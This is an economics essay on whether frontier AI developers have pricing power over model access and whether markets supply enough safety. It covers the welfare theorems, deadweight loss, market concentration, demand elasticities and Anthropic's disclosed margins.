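# Market Power in Frontier AI Access and Whether Markets Supply Enough Safety

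## What do the welfare theorems and deadweight loss actually say?

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. These companies run their strongest models on servers they control and sell access to those models. Some customers pay by the token, a small piece of text used to measure and bill usage. Others pay a monthly subscription, and large organizations often negotiate their own contracts. The access price is what a customer pays under any of these arrangements.

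Developers also spend money on safety. They test models before release, train them to decline dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, protect the trained parameters from theft, and monitor for misuse after release. They decide how much of this to do largely on commercial grounds, based on what it costs and what customers will pay for.

The two fundamental theorems of welfare economics are the core of economists' standard results on when separate decisions by buyers and sellers add up to an efficient outcome. Deadweight loss is the usual measure of how far a market falls short of that outcome. Anyone who argues on efficiency grounds for leaving AI safety to developers and their customers has to rely on these results or something close to them, so the details matter, including those that introductory courses tend to skip.

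### Customer safety and external safety

Spending on safety buys two kinds of protection. Customer safety protects the buyer of an AI service. For example, a law firm that uploads client files wants a model that will not leak them, and a software company wants a coding agent that will not delete its database. External safety protects people who are not party to the sale, such as the patients of a hospital whose network an attacker breaks into with a model's help, or the people who would catch a disease engineered with a model's help.

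The two kinds of safety differ in who bears the harm. A developer's budget won't separate them, because the same engineering often supplies both. For example, an agent that stays within the limits its user sets is safer for the user and for strangers whose systems it might otherwise disrupt. But demand for the two kinds reaches the developer differently. The law firm can decide what confidentiality is worth to it and pay more for a better service, whereas the hospital's patients have no dealings with the developer.

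Economists would describe the patients' position as an externality, a cost or benefit to people outside a transaction that the price does not reflect. External safety is often also a public good, meaning that one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others, and that it is hard to exclude people who have not paid. If a developer's filters prevent an epidemic, everyone who would have fallen ill benefits, including people who never paid for its models. Customer safety is closer to an ordinary product feature, like the reliability of a delivery van.

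### The first theorem and its proof

The theorems concern a simplified economy with a fixed list of goods, each with one price, and a number of consumers and firms. Each consumer starts with some goods, owns shares in firms and ranks the bundles of goods they could consume. Each firm has a production set, which contains every combination of inputs and outputs it can carry out.

A Walrasian equilibrium is a set of prices and an allocation of goods such that each firm makes the largest profit it can at those prices, each consumer has the bundle they like best among those they can afford, and supply equals demand for every good. An allocation is Pareto efficient if no feasible alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

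Preferences are locally nonsatiated if, for any bundle and any distance from it, however small, the consumer strictly prefers some other bundle within that distance. In other words, there is always some small change the consumer would prefer.

The first welfare theorem is that if all consumers' preferences are locally nonsatiated, every Walrasian equilibrium allocation is Pareto efficient. This statement comes from *Econ 603* (Börgers, 2021), graduate lecture notes adapted mostly from the standard textbook by Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu each published a version of the modern proof in 1951, but the belief is much older. In *Valuation equilibrium and Pareto optimum*, a 1954 paper put online in 2013, Debreu (2013) called the contents of both welfare theorems "old beliefs in economics" and combined his and Arrow's proofs under weaker assumptions.

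The proof is short and shows where each assumption is needed. In it, p stands for the equilibrium prices, x for what consumers get, y for what firms produce (with inputs as negative numbers) and ω for what consumers have at the start. If the equilibrium were not efficient, there would be a feasible alternative, x′ and y′, that everyone likes at least as well and at least one person strictly prefers.

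1. Whoever strictly prefers the alternative could not have afforded it. Had it been within that person's income at prices p, he or she would have bought it. So the new bundle costs more than that person's income.
2. For everyone else the new bundle costs at least as much as their income. If it cost less, local nonsatiation would supply a slightly different bundle, still affordable and strictly better, and the person would have chosen that one over the equilibrium bundle.
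3. Add up over all consumers. Total income equals the value of the initial goods plus all profits, so p·Σx′ > p·Σω + p·Σy.
4. Firms were already making the largest profit possible at prices p, so the alternative production plans cannot be worth more: p·Σy ≥ p·Σy′. It follows that p·Σx′ > p·Σω + p·Σy′.
5. The alternative is feasible, though, which means that people consume exactly what was there plus what firms made: Σx′ = Σω + Σy′. The two sides of the last inequality are therefore the same number, and no number is greater than itself. The supposed alternative cannot exist.

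The argument doesn't require anyone to plan the outcome, or even to know it. In *General Equilibrium*, Levin (2006) proves the theorem for an economy with trade but no production. He treats it as formal support for Adam Smith's claim that people who pursue their own interests can end up serving everyone's. He also advises readers to withhold judgment on real markets, since the model contains what he calls "heroic implicit assumptions".

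Pareto efficiency requires only that nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Levin points out that an allocation can meet this standard even when one person has everything and everyone else has nothing. An efficient AI market could therefore leave most people poor or badly protected.

### What the proof takes for granted

The first welfare theorem explicitly assumes only local nonsatiation. Börgers warns that its other assumptions, price-taking behavior and the absence of externalities, are "hidden, but strong."

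A price-taker is a buyer or seller too small to affect the market price. Steps 1 and 4 depend on price-taking, because both use the old prices p to value the alternative. If a firm knows that selling more will lower its price, it does not choose its output by multiplying quantities by a fixed price, so step 4 no longer describes its behavior. Such a firm has market power, the ability to keep its price above marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit) without losing all its customers. For AI services, price-taking would fail if a developer could charge more for access than it costs to answer one more request and still keep much of its business.

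Levin separately lists the assumption that everyone faces the same prices, which is easy to overlook because the notation uses a single p for everyone. This assumption would fail if one company negotiated a discount and paid less than another for identical tokens.

The theorem also needs a market for everything people care about. Step 1 says that a person who prefers the alternative could have bought it if it had been cheap enough. This holds only if the alternative is better because of something in that person's own bundle that has a price. A hospital patient might gladly give up a little income for a lower chance of a cyberattack, but nobody sells a reduction in the risk from other people's use of AI, so we can't infer how much the patient values it from the fact that they didn't buy it. For AI services, the assumption would fail if strangers bore a risk from a model and could neither pay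 its developer to reduce the risk nor charge the developer for imposing it. Such a risk is an externality, and external safety fits this description closely.

Local nonsatiation is the least troublesome condition. It would fail only if customers reached a point where no small change in what they consume, AI or otherwise, would make them better off. A subscriber with an unlimited plan may have no use for another token, but the condition still holds if a little more of something else would make that subscriber better off.

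Textbooks often add full information to the list of assumptions. In the formal model it is not a separate assumption, because consumers rank bundles of goods whose properties are known by definition. A thousand tokens from a service that leaks confidential files once in ten thousand sessions is therefore a different good from a thousand tokens from a service that leaks them once in ten million, and each has its own price. If buyers cannot tell the two apart, they in effect buy a mixture of them at a single price, and there is no separate market for the safer good. This would happen with AI services if customers could not find out, before they paid, which of two models was more likely to harm them.

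The theorem covers customer safety only when customers can see the safety level, developers offer every level for which there is demand, and each level has a price that its seller takes as given. These conditions are needed even though the harm falls on the person who pays.

### The second theorem and the problem of fixed costs

The first theorem starts from whatever equilibrium a market reaches. The second starts from any Pareto efficient allocation, perhaps one that a government prefers because it is more equal. Under stronger assumptions, there are prices and lump-sum transfers that make that allocation a Walrasian equilibrium.

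A lump-sum transfer is a payment or tax that does not depend on anything the person does. The transfers add up to zero across the population, and each one equals the cost of a person's target bundle minus the value of that person's own goods and shares. Income taxes are not lump-sum, because people can reduce them by earning less. A tax on tokens would not be lump-sum either, because a company can reduce it by using fewer tokens.

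The extra assumptions are mainly about convexity. A set is convex if, whenever it contains two points, it also contains every mixture of them. Börgers requires this of each consumer's set of possible bundles and of each firm's production set. He also requires, roughly, that if a person likes two bundles at least as well as a third, they like any mixture of the two at least as well as the third. He again assumes local nonsatiation, and adds continuous preferences and a condition he concedes is "embarrassingly strong", that consumption bundles contain a positive amount of every good. The proof uses two sets, the totals of goods that the economy can produce and the totals that would suffice to make somebody better off and nobody worse off. If the target allocation is efficient, these sets do not overlap. Because both are convex, a flat surface fits between them, and its slope gives the prices.

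Large fixed costs violate the assumption that production sets are convex. Suppose a developer must spend an amount F to train a model and then 20 for each unit of access it supplies. It can spend nothing and supply nothing, or spend F + 1,600 and supply 80 units. If its production set were convex, it could also choose the midpoint of these two plans, supplying 40 units for F/2 + 800. But it must pay all of F to supply any units, so 40 units cost F + 800. Börgers notes that convexity rules out increasing returns to scale of this kind and calls the assumption very restrictive. For AI services, it would fail if the average cost of access fell as a developer served more customers with a model it had already paid to train.

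Levin stresses that convexity is crucial for the second theorem but not for the first, and the five steps above never mention it. But the first theorem applies only if an equilibrium exists, and with a fixed cost there may be none. At any price of 20 or less, a price-taking developer cannot recover F and would not train the model. At any price above 20, it would want to sell without limit, because each further unit adds to profit. No price therefore equates supply and demand, so the first theorem is still true but does not apply. This is partly why Arrow and Debreu, in a paper they presented to the Econometric Society in December 1952, considered the existence of an equilibrium a basic question for normative economics as well as for describing markets.

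Even where the assumptions hold, a government applying the second theorem must know which efficient allocation it wants and which transfers would lead there. Levin observes that the necessary redistribution may be very large. The theorem is sometimes used to argue that questions of fairness about AI can wait, since society can let markets run and share out the gains later. In practice, this argument holds only to the extent that governments make the transfers.

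### Deadweight loss in a small example

The theorems give a yes-or-no answer, so to measure a shortfall, economists usually add up gains in money within one market. Börgers gives the conditions under which this method is exact. In his quasi-linear model, each consumer's satisfaction equals the money left over for everything else plus an amount that depends only on how much of the good he or she consumes. Consumers then buy until the value of one more unit equals its price, and price-taking firms produce until marginal cost equals the price. In this special case, an allocation is Pareto efficient when it maximizes the sum of everyone's satisfaction.

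The chapter *Partial and General Equilibrium* gives looser conditions under which the method is still fairly accurate. The good must be a small part of the economy and a small part of buyers' budgets. Both assumptions are reasonable for a household with a chatbot subscription, but more doubtful for a start-up that spends much of its revenue on tokens, or for AI as a whole if it becomes a large input to many industries.

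Suppose that buyers' demand for AI access follows the rule P = 100 − Q, where Q is the number of units sold and P is the highest price at which buyers will take all Q units. A unit is some fixed block of tokens. The first unit goes to someone who values it at almost 100, and the eightieth to someone who values it at 20. Each unit costs 20 to supply, no matter how many are supplied. The example ignores fixed costs for now and holds the quality of the service, including its safety, constant.

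If sellers take the price as given, competition brings it down to 20 and buyers take 80 units. Everyone who values access at more than it costs to provide gets it. Buyers gain the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they do pay, which is called consumer surplus. On a graph this is a triangle 80 wide and 80 high, with an area of 3,200.

A single seller does better by selling less, because to sell one more unit it has to lower the price of all the units it was already selling. At 40 units the price is 60 and revenue is 2,400. A forty-first unit would lower the price to 59 and raise revenue by only 19, but it costs 20 to supply. Vartiainen, in *Decisions and Market*, derives the general rule that the seller picks the price at which P + x(P)/x′(P) equals marginal cost, where x(P) is the quantity that buyers demand and x′(P) is how fast that quantity changes with the price.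 Since buyers demand less as the price rises, the second term is negative and the price must be above marginal cost. Here x(P) is 100 − P and x′(P) is −1, so the rule becomes P − (100 − P) = 20, and P is 60.

| | Sellers take the price as given | A single seller sets the price |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 20 | 60 |
| Units sold | 80 | 40 |
| Consumer surplus | 3,200 | 800 |
| Profit before fixed costs | 0 | 1,600 |
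| Total gains from trade | 3,200 | 2,400 |

Buyers lose 2,400 when the price rises from 20 to 60. Of this, 1,600 goes to the seller. In the model, this is a transfer rather than waste, because the seller's owners are people too. A developer would also have to recover the cost of training from this money. Nobody receives the other 800. This is the deadweight loss, the gains from trade that disappear because output differs from the efficient amount. Vartiainen defines it as the area between what each missing unit is worth to its buyer and what it costs to make. That gap falls from 40 to zero across the 40 missing units, so the loss is ½ × 40 × 40 = 800.

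That figure measures only the loss from missing sales. The example holds safety constant, so the figure would be 800 whether the model were harmless or dangerous.

### What follows when an assumption fails

Under the first theorem, the equilibrium is efficient if the assumptions hold. If one of them fails, efficiency is no longer guaranteed, but the outcome may still be efficient. For instance, if the single seller in the example could charge each buyer exactly what access is worth to that buyer, it would supply all 80 units, because selling to a new customer would no longer lower the price for the others. Neither price-taking nor the single price for everyone would hold, but there would be no deadweight loss, and the seller would keep the whole 3,200.

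An inefficient market also doesn't prove that regulation would do better. The loss of 800 comes from comparing the single seller with an ideal, which a real regulator may not reach either. The regulator may lack information or respond to pressure from the companies it oversees. It may also correct one failure while another remains, which can leave people worse off than before, according to the theory of second best. In the example, a regulator that knew the cost of a unit could cap the price at 20 and recover the full 800, if someone else paid for training. If it misjudged the cost and set the cap at 15, the seller would stop selling, and the 2,400 of gains that buyers and seller shared at a price of 60 would be lost too.

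## Do frontier AI developers take prices or set them?

A company that took the market price as given would lose almost all its customers if it charged slightly more than its rivals. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which a seller's sales fall when it raises its price by 1% and nothing else changes. For a price-taker that percentage is enormous. For a seller with market power it is smaller, and rearranging Vartiainen's pricing rule gives the exact relationship:

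(price − marginal cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ elasticity

In the example, the single seller charges 60 and sells 40 units. Raising the price by 1%, or 0.6, would reduce its sales by 0.6 units, or 1.5%. The elasticity is therefore 1.5, and the markup of 40 is two thirds of the price.

Developers don't publish their elasticities or marginal costs, so researchers have counted sellers, tracked list prices and studied which models customers choose. Since October 2026 they have also had the financial accounts of one frontier developer, Anthropic. None of this evidence is conclusive, and the terms on which developers sell access are at least as informative.

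### Concentration and falling prices

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all sellers. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of ten equal sellers scores 1,000. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, calculates that the index for language-model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from 2.2 equal sellers to 4.8. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% within 18 months. The four largest companies still held 81%.

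Du calls the 2026 market "moderately concentrated" because its Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,086 is below 2,500, the threshold American antitrust agencies formerly used for a highly concentrated market. Their 2023 merger guidelines lowered that threshold to 1,800, so the same figure now indicates a highly concentrated market. The market shares behind the index are hard to check because the three datasets Du describes contain prices and technical details rather than sales. The index also treats all language models as one market, so it overstates the choice of sellers for customers whose work only the best models can do.

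Du's price data cover 318 models listed on 28 March 2026 by OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers access many companies' models. Du also collected 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 by hand, 36 of them from OpenAI and Anthropic. Prices halved about every 1.1 years among models that cost less than $0.50 per million input tokens, and about every 1.6 years among those that cost between $0.50 and $5. Du found no steady decline above $5, and time explains only 3% of the variation in flagship prices.

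The contrast between tiers is less clear than it looks. Du defines the tiers partly by price, so a flagship model that becomes cheap stops being a flagship. Du's illustration of falling prices in the middle tier starts with GPT-4 at $30, far above that tier's upper limit. Prices in the cheaper tiers did not fall smoothly either, since time explains only 19% of the price variation in the cheapest tier and 31% in the middle one. The evidence that customers keep paying for new, expensive models seems solid. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a Bay Area Science talk abstract by a group of economists, reports that average prices weighted by use stayed relatively flat while the price of a given level of intelligence fell.

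Falling prices would not rule out market power. If the cost of a unit in the example dropped from 20 to 10, price-taking sellers would lower their price by the full 10. The single seller would also lower its price, but only from 60 to 55, and would keep half of the saving.

Du's best evidence of market power is DeepSeek's entry into the market. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. In early 2025 DeepSeek began selling R1, a similar model, for $0.55. Du argues that o1's price must have reflected market power, because no company could profitably charge $0.55 if this kind of reasoning were inherently expensive. This is plausible, but o1 may have cost more to run than R1, and DeepSeek may have been willing to lose money to win customers.

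### How customers respond to price

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter. Across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. This comparison between models does not establish that each developer faces an elasticity of about 0.06, which would give it almost unlimited power over its price.

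An elasticity of 0.06 can't be right for a seller that wants profit, unless it is giving up money now to gain customers later. At that elasticity, a seller that raised its price by 10% would lose only 0.6% of its sales. Its revenue would rise by more than 9% and its costs would fall slightly, so it would keep raising the price until customers began to leave in larger numbers.

Comparing price and use across models is misleading because expensive models tend to be better. Suppose that one model costs $1 and another costs $10, and that customers buy the same number of tokens from each because the second is much more capable. A chart of price against use would show a flat line, as if price made no difference. But the chart doesn't show what would happen if the second developer raised its price to $11. The developer might lose most of its customers if a third company sold an equally capable model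 at $10. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin 2025) points out that measuring the response to price requires price changes within a single model, and even then the response over a few weeks may differ from the response over years.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives preliminary estimates of short-run elasticities just above one, using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. If a developer set its price based on an elasticity of 1.1, the formula above would imply a markup of 91% of the price. But customers that have built software around one model need time to test and adopt another, so the long-run elasticity is probably higher. A developer that takes future sales into account therefore has reason to charge less than the short-run elasticity implies.

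Fradkin's own evidence comes from daily use on OpenRouter from January to April 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet arrived, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped sharply, but use of comparable models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta showed no obvious change. Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly became popular without visibly taking customers from other models, which suggests that it attracted new uses.

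Customers also stayed with Claude when a cheaper model scored better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. If the two had been interchangeable, few people would have paid for Claude. Fradkin concludes that models are differentiated, meaning that at the same price some customers prefer one and some another, and that this lets developers charge more than marginal cost.

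However, he also found that popular apps used several models at once. The coding apps Cline and Roo Code sent most of their tokens to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they also sent many to Gemini, DeepSeek and others. An app that already has connections to four developers can move work between them quickly. But an app's total combines the choices of many people, so each user may not switch readily. In the broader data that Demirer and colleagues studied, a growing share of firms used more than one model, but most firms still concentrated their use on one.

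Customers seem especially slow to move between proprietary models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public so that anyone with the hardware can run them. Demirer and colleagues, as quoted in whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, found that open models were 90% cheaper than closed models of the same measured intelligence, yet their share of tokens stayed below 30%. Lisk (2026) estimated demand on OpenRouter over 27 weeks and found that a 10% price rise for one product increased the use of another product of the same type, open or proprietary, by about 1.3% on average. Substitution between the two types was much weaker. Lisk had to combine models into composite products and assume the total size of the market, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact number.

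All of these studies rely on data from OpenRouter, which was a small part of the market when Fradkin collected his data. He calculated that its customers spent a little over $200,000 a day in April 2025 on all developers' models combined. Anthropic alone took in an average of more than $6 million a day in the first half of that year. OpenRouter's traffic is heavily weighted towards coding and role-play, and it excludes people who use ChatGPT directly. Its customers chose a service designed to make switching easy, so other businesses may well switch less.

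### Anthropic's markup

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus an American company must file before it sells shares to the public. It gives a frontier developer's costs in unusual detail. The table follows the breakdown in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Tom's Hardware estimated the figures in the rows for free access and training.

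| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Computing cost of serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Share of revenue that remains once customers have been served | 12% | 85% |
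| Share that remains once marketing and fees to partners are also paid | 2% | 66% |

Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026, as The Indian Express (2026) reports, but most of that went into training and research. Those costs don't rise when a customer sends one more request, so they are not part of marginal cost. Subtracting only the cost of serving customers leaves 85% of revenue. Some of the fees that Anthropic pays to the cloud companies that resell Claude also rise with sales, so the markup over marginal cost is between 66% and 85% of the price. If Anthropic set prices to maximize its current profit, the formula would imply an elasticity between about 1.2 and 1.5, whereas a price-taker's would be many times larger.

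There are two reasons for caution. Anthropic may not be maximizing current profit, and as a public benefit corporation it must legally balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. More importantly, when computing power is short, the average cost of serving customers is a poor guide to the cost of serving one more. Anthropic told investors that demand for its services had consistently exceeded the computing power available. When that happens, an extra request takes capacity away from research or requires the company to rent more at short notice.

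*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes an amended prospectus that puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion and its spending on short-term computing contracts at $5.0 billion. The company says this capacity costs significantly more than what it buys under multi-year deals. Subtracting the half-year figure from the nine-month total in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) gives about $9.9 billion for all computing in the quarter, so short-term capacity made up roughly half of the bill. Marginal cost was therefore well above the average. In such a shortage, even price-takers would have charged more than their running costs, and economists call the excess a scarcity rent.

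So the 85% margin overstates Anthropic's market power, though nobody outside the company can say by how much. The arrival of cheaper capacity will allow a better test. Anthropic has signed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. If the margin stays high once customers no longer compete for scarce capacity, scarcity can't explain it.

Anthropic's 2024 finances don't fit a price-taker either. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025), the company spent $1.94 on servers for every dollar of revenue that year. A company that took the price as given and cared only about that year's profit would have stopped selling. Selling at a loss made sense as an investment, either because Anthropic expected its costs to fall or because it expected to keep some of its customers after raising prices above the cost of serving them.

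A developer can charge a large markup and still earn little profit. Anthropic made operating losses of $693 million in the first half of 2026 and $567 million in the third quarter. Its models also go out of date quickly, and those released in the previous six months brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue (OnlyCFO, *Anthropic's S-1*, 2026). When OnlyCFO counts half of research and development as a cost of sales, an arbitrary share chosen for illustration, the margin for the first half of the year falls to about 55%. This is a sensible way to assess Anthropic's profitability, but it is a poor guide to market power, which depends on the cost of one more unit.

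### Fixed costs

Selling access at marginal cost cannot pay for training, as the earlier fixed-cost example showed, so a developer needs some market power to fund training from sales. Investors can cover the gap for a time, as Anthropic's did in 2024, but they do so hoping for a markup later.

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra describe competition among the leading developers as fierce, but argue that economies of scale and scope could concentrate the market over time. A larger developer can spread the cost of training over more customers, and one general model can serve many industries. They worry that the market might tip towards one or two companies, and that companies that operate at several stages of production, from chips to apps, might use their position at one stage to gain control of another.

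The fixed cost of training varies widely between models. Du cites estimates of $340 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $5.4 million for DeepSeek-V3. Across 18 models, a 1% higher training cost went with a 0.43% higher access price. Models that cost more to train are usually better, and customers will pay more for them, so this doesn't show that developers pass on the cost of training. In the example, neither a price-taker nor a single seller would change its price because of money it had already spent.

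### Contracts, usage limits and token counts

A Walrasian equilibrium has one price for each good, but Anthropic's larger customers can negotiate discounts from its list prices. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, and some large ones had agreed to spend a minimum amount over one or more years. Around 250 customers spent at least $10 million in the year to September. Discounts can persist because, as Du notes, customers cannot store or resell tokens, so a company with a cheap contract can't stock up and undercut the developer.

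Negotiation gives buyers power too. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers had no long-term commitment. When one of the five asks for a discount, Anthropic has to consider what it would lose if that customer left, and neither side is taking the price as given.

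Developers also ration their services by limiting how much customers can use. In a price-taking market, a shortage pushes the price up until the amount people want equals the amount available. When Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code became popular and computing power ran short, the company restricted its use instead, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* says usage limits frustrated many customers. For someone on a fixed monthly subscription, a tighter limit works like a price increase, since the same fee buys fewer tokens. A customer who would pay more per token to avoid the limit cannot buy more at the market price.

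Prices are harder still to compare because models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. Many models also produce reasoning tokens, intermediate steps that count as output even when the developer hides the text from the customer. A customer who can't see these tokens can't verify how many there were or whether the task needed them. Customers care about the cost of a finished task, which can change while the price per token stays the same.

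Anthropic's September release of Claude Opus 5.5 shows how far a model's list price and its cost per task can diverge. The company cut the list price by 20% but says the cost per task fell by about 40% compared with Opus 5, which implies that the new model used about a quarter fewer billed tokens per task. If a new version instead used a quarter more tokens for the same work, customers' bills would rise by a quarter at the same list price, and they might take a while to notice.

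### Refusing customers and owning rivals

A price-taker has no reason to refuse a customer who will pay the market price, and refusal wouldn't hurt the customer, who could buy the same product elsewhere. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI said it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, which makes coding software, and proposed 12 November as the date. Cursor had just been bought by SpaceX, which also owns a developer that competes with OpenAI. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, the decision matters to Cursor only because OpenAI's models are not interchangeable with others. Cursor can still offer its users other developers' models, so it stands to lose only part of its product. Developers also withhold some models for safety reasons, which is a separate issue.

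SpaceX's subsidiary SpaceXAI also competes with Anthropic while supplying it, having agreed to rent it up to $120.5 billion of computing power. Either side can cancel the contracts with 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027. Such arrangements are common. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes how Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and how they and Microsoft rent it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it.

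An AI developer that owns a stake in a rival can have less reason to compete on price. Suppose Google cuts the price of Gemini and wins a customer from Claude. Google gains the customer, but its stake in Anthropic loses some value. A competitor with no stake would keep the whole gain, so it would have more reason to cut its price. According to the prospectus, Anthropic's strategic partners are the main holders of a class of non-voting shares. The lack of votes doesn't remove this incentive, because non-voting shares also lose value when Anthropic loses customers.

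The second way is through costs, because a cloud company that sees its customer as a competitor may offer it less capacity or worse terms. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft for this reason. Long contracts offer some protection. Anthropic must pay all three large minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, so they would not lose that income by competing hard with Claude.

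Google's models were much cheaper on average than Anthropic's in Fradkin's 2025 data, which suggests that Google was not holding back to protect its stake in Anthropic, even if the stake gave it an incentive to do so.

### What keeps prices down

Open-weight models are the strongest evidence of competition. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that they lag closed models by only about four months on average, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Because the parameters are public, many hosting companies can sell the same model. A host that charged noticeably more than the others for the same speed and reliability would lose its customers, so hosts are close to price-takers.

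Open models limit what a frontier developer can charge, but they don't force its price down to marginal cost. Suppose buyers in the example can also use an open model, which hosts sell at its cost of 20 per unit. Each buyer values a unit of it at 30 less than a unit of the frontier model. Buyers would be better off with the open model if frontier access cost more than 50, so the single seller has to lower its price from 60 to 50. It still makes 30 on every unit. If the difference in value shrank to 5, the seller could charge no more than 25. In practice, the difference depends on the task, and may be close to zero for sorting emails and very large for a long piece of software engineering.

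Figures from Vercel, a platform that routes requests to different models, are consistent with this pattern. Open models processed 13% of its text in April 2026 and more than half in August, yet Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of customer spending on the platform that summer. Customers apparently moved a lot of routine work to cheap models within a few months and kept paying high prices for the rest. This shift was much faster than the older OpenRouter studies would suggest, so estimates of weak substitution from 2025 may already be out of date.

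List prices have come down as well. OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models to a fifth of its previous level in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Opus in September. Business customers had been complaining. The head of one company told Axios (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026) that some open models were just as good and much cheaper, and he called the risk of customers switching "existential".

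So far the effect on Anthropic's accounts is modest. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that, according to the amended prospectus, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is about 3% of what third-quarter revenue would have been without them, assuming the same sales volumes. Some of the cuts came only in the last month of the quarter, so later accounts will show more of their effect. But Anthropic also says that it preserved its margins when it cut prices in September. Customers paid less because the models had become more efficient, not because the company reduced its markup.

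None of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has remained the best for long, and in April 2026 Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp. This turnover limits how long any one developer can exploit a lead. But it gives customers only limited protection, because the lead has mostly passed among the same few companies. A customer who insists on the best model has only one seller to buy from at any given time, even though that seller changes.

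### The answer depends on the customer and the model

When many hosts offer the same open-weight model, each host has little control over the price and is roughly a price taker. Software companies that need cheap text processing in large volumes can compare hosts by price and switch easily. Small proprietary models compete with these services, so they can't cost much more unless they are faster or better. Developers may still release open models for reasons other than hosting revenue.

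Developers set the prices of the newest and most capable models. Each developer chooses its list price by considering a few rivals whose models are similar but not identical, and it also chooses the limits on use. The markup may be large, although scarce computing power makes its size uncertain. An ordinary business that needs one of these models for difficult work takes the list price as given. Very large customers can bargain, so the price they pay depends on how easily each side could do without the other.

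There is less evidence about household subscribers than about any other group. The OpenRouter studies leave them out, and the prospectus figures do not separate the markup on subscriptions from the markup on business use. Households can't negotiate, but they can usually use free versions of several chatbots instead, which limits what casual users will pay. Someone who depends on an expensive plan for work is more like a small business.

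The boundary between these markets also moves. If open models remain about four months behind, competing hosts will within a year offer models that can do the tasks only frontier models can do today. Developers therefore have market power mainly in access to their newest models, and they have to train new ones to keep it.

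## How much is lost through high access prices, and what does that figure leave out?

In the running example, a single seller that charges 60 instead of 20 causes a deadweight loss of 800. That calculation uses the whole demand curve, which nobody knows for AI access. Economists therefore usually estimate deadweight loss from the markup and the elasticity of demand.

### From a markup to a loss

The Lerner index is the markup over marginal cost as a share of the price. It is zero for a seller that charges marginal cost and approaches one when marginal cost is a tiny part of the price. In the example it is two thirds.

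The loss is a triangle. Its height is the markup, which equals the price times the Lerner index L. Its base is the number of extra units that buyers would take if the price fell to marginal cost, or roughly current sales times the elasticity times L. Half of height times base gives:

deadweight loss ≈ ½ × elasticity × L² × revenue

With an elasticity of 1.5 and revenue of 2,400, this gives ½ × 1.5 × (2/3)² × 2,400 = 800. The formula is exact here because the demand curve is a straight line. For a given elasticity, the loss rises with the square of the markup, so small markups cause very little loss.

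### Harberger's estimate and its critics

Arnold Harberger was the first to apply this method to a large part of an economy, in *Monopoly and Resource Allocation*, a 1954 paper on American manufacturing (reprinted as Harberger, 2009). He had no data on marginal costs, so he assumed that average cost, including a normal return on capital, was the same at every level of output. Marginal cost then equals average cost, and any industry with an above-average return on capital must be charging more than marginal cost. In his illustration, an industry earns 20% on $10 million of capital while the average return is 10%, so it has $1 million of excess profit.

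Harberger used profit figures for 73 industries from 1924 to 1928, assumed an elasticity of one for all of them, and calculated a loss of $59 million a year, less than 0.1% of national income. Correcting for the value that companies placed on patents and goodwill raised the loss to $81 million, just over 0.1%. Harberger wrote that he was "amazed at this result", particularly because he had tried to choose assumptions that would make the loss look large.

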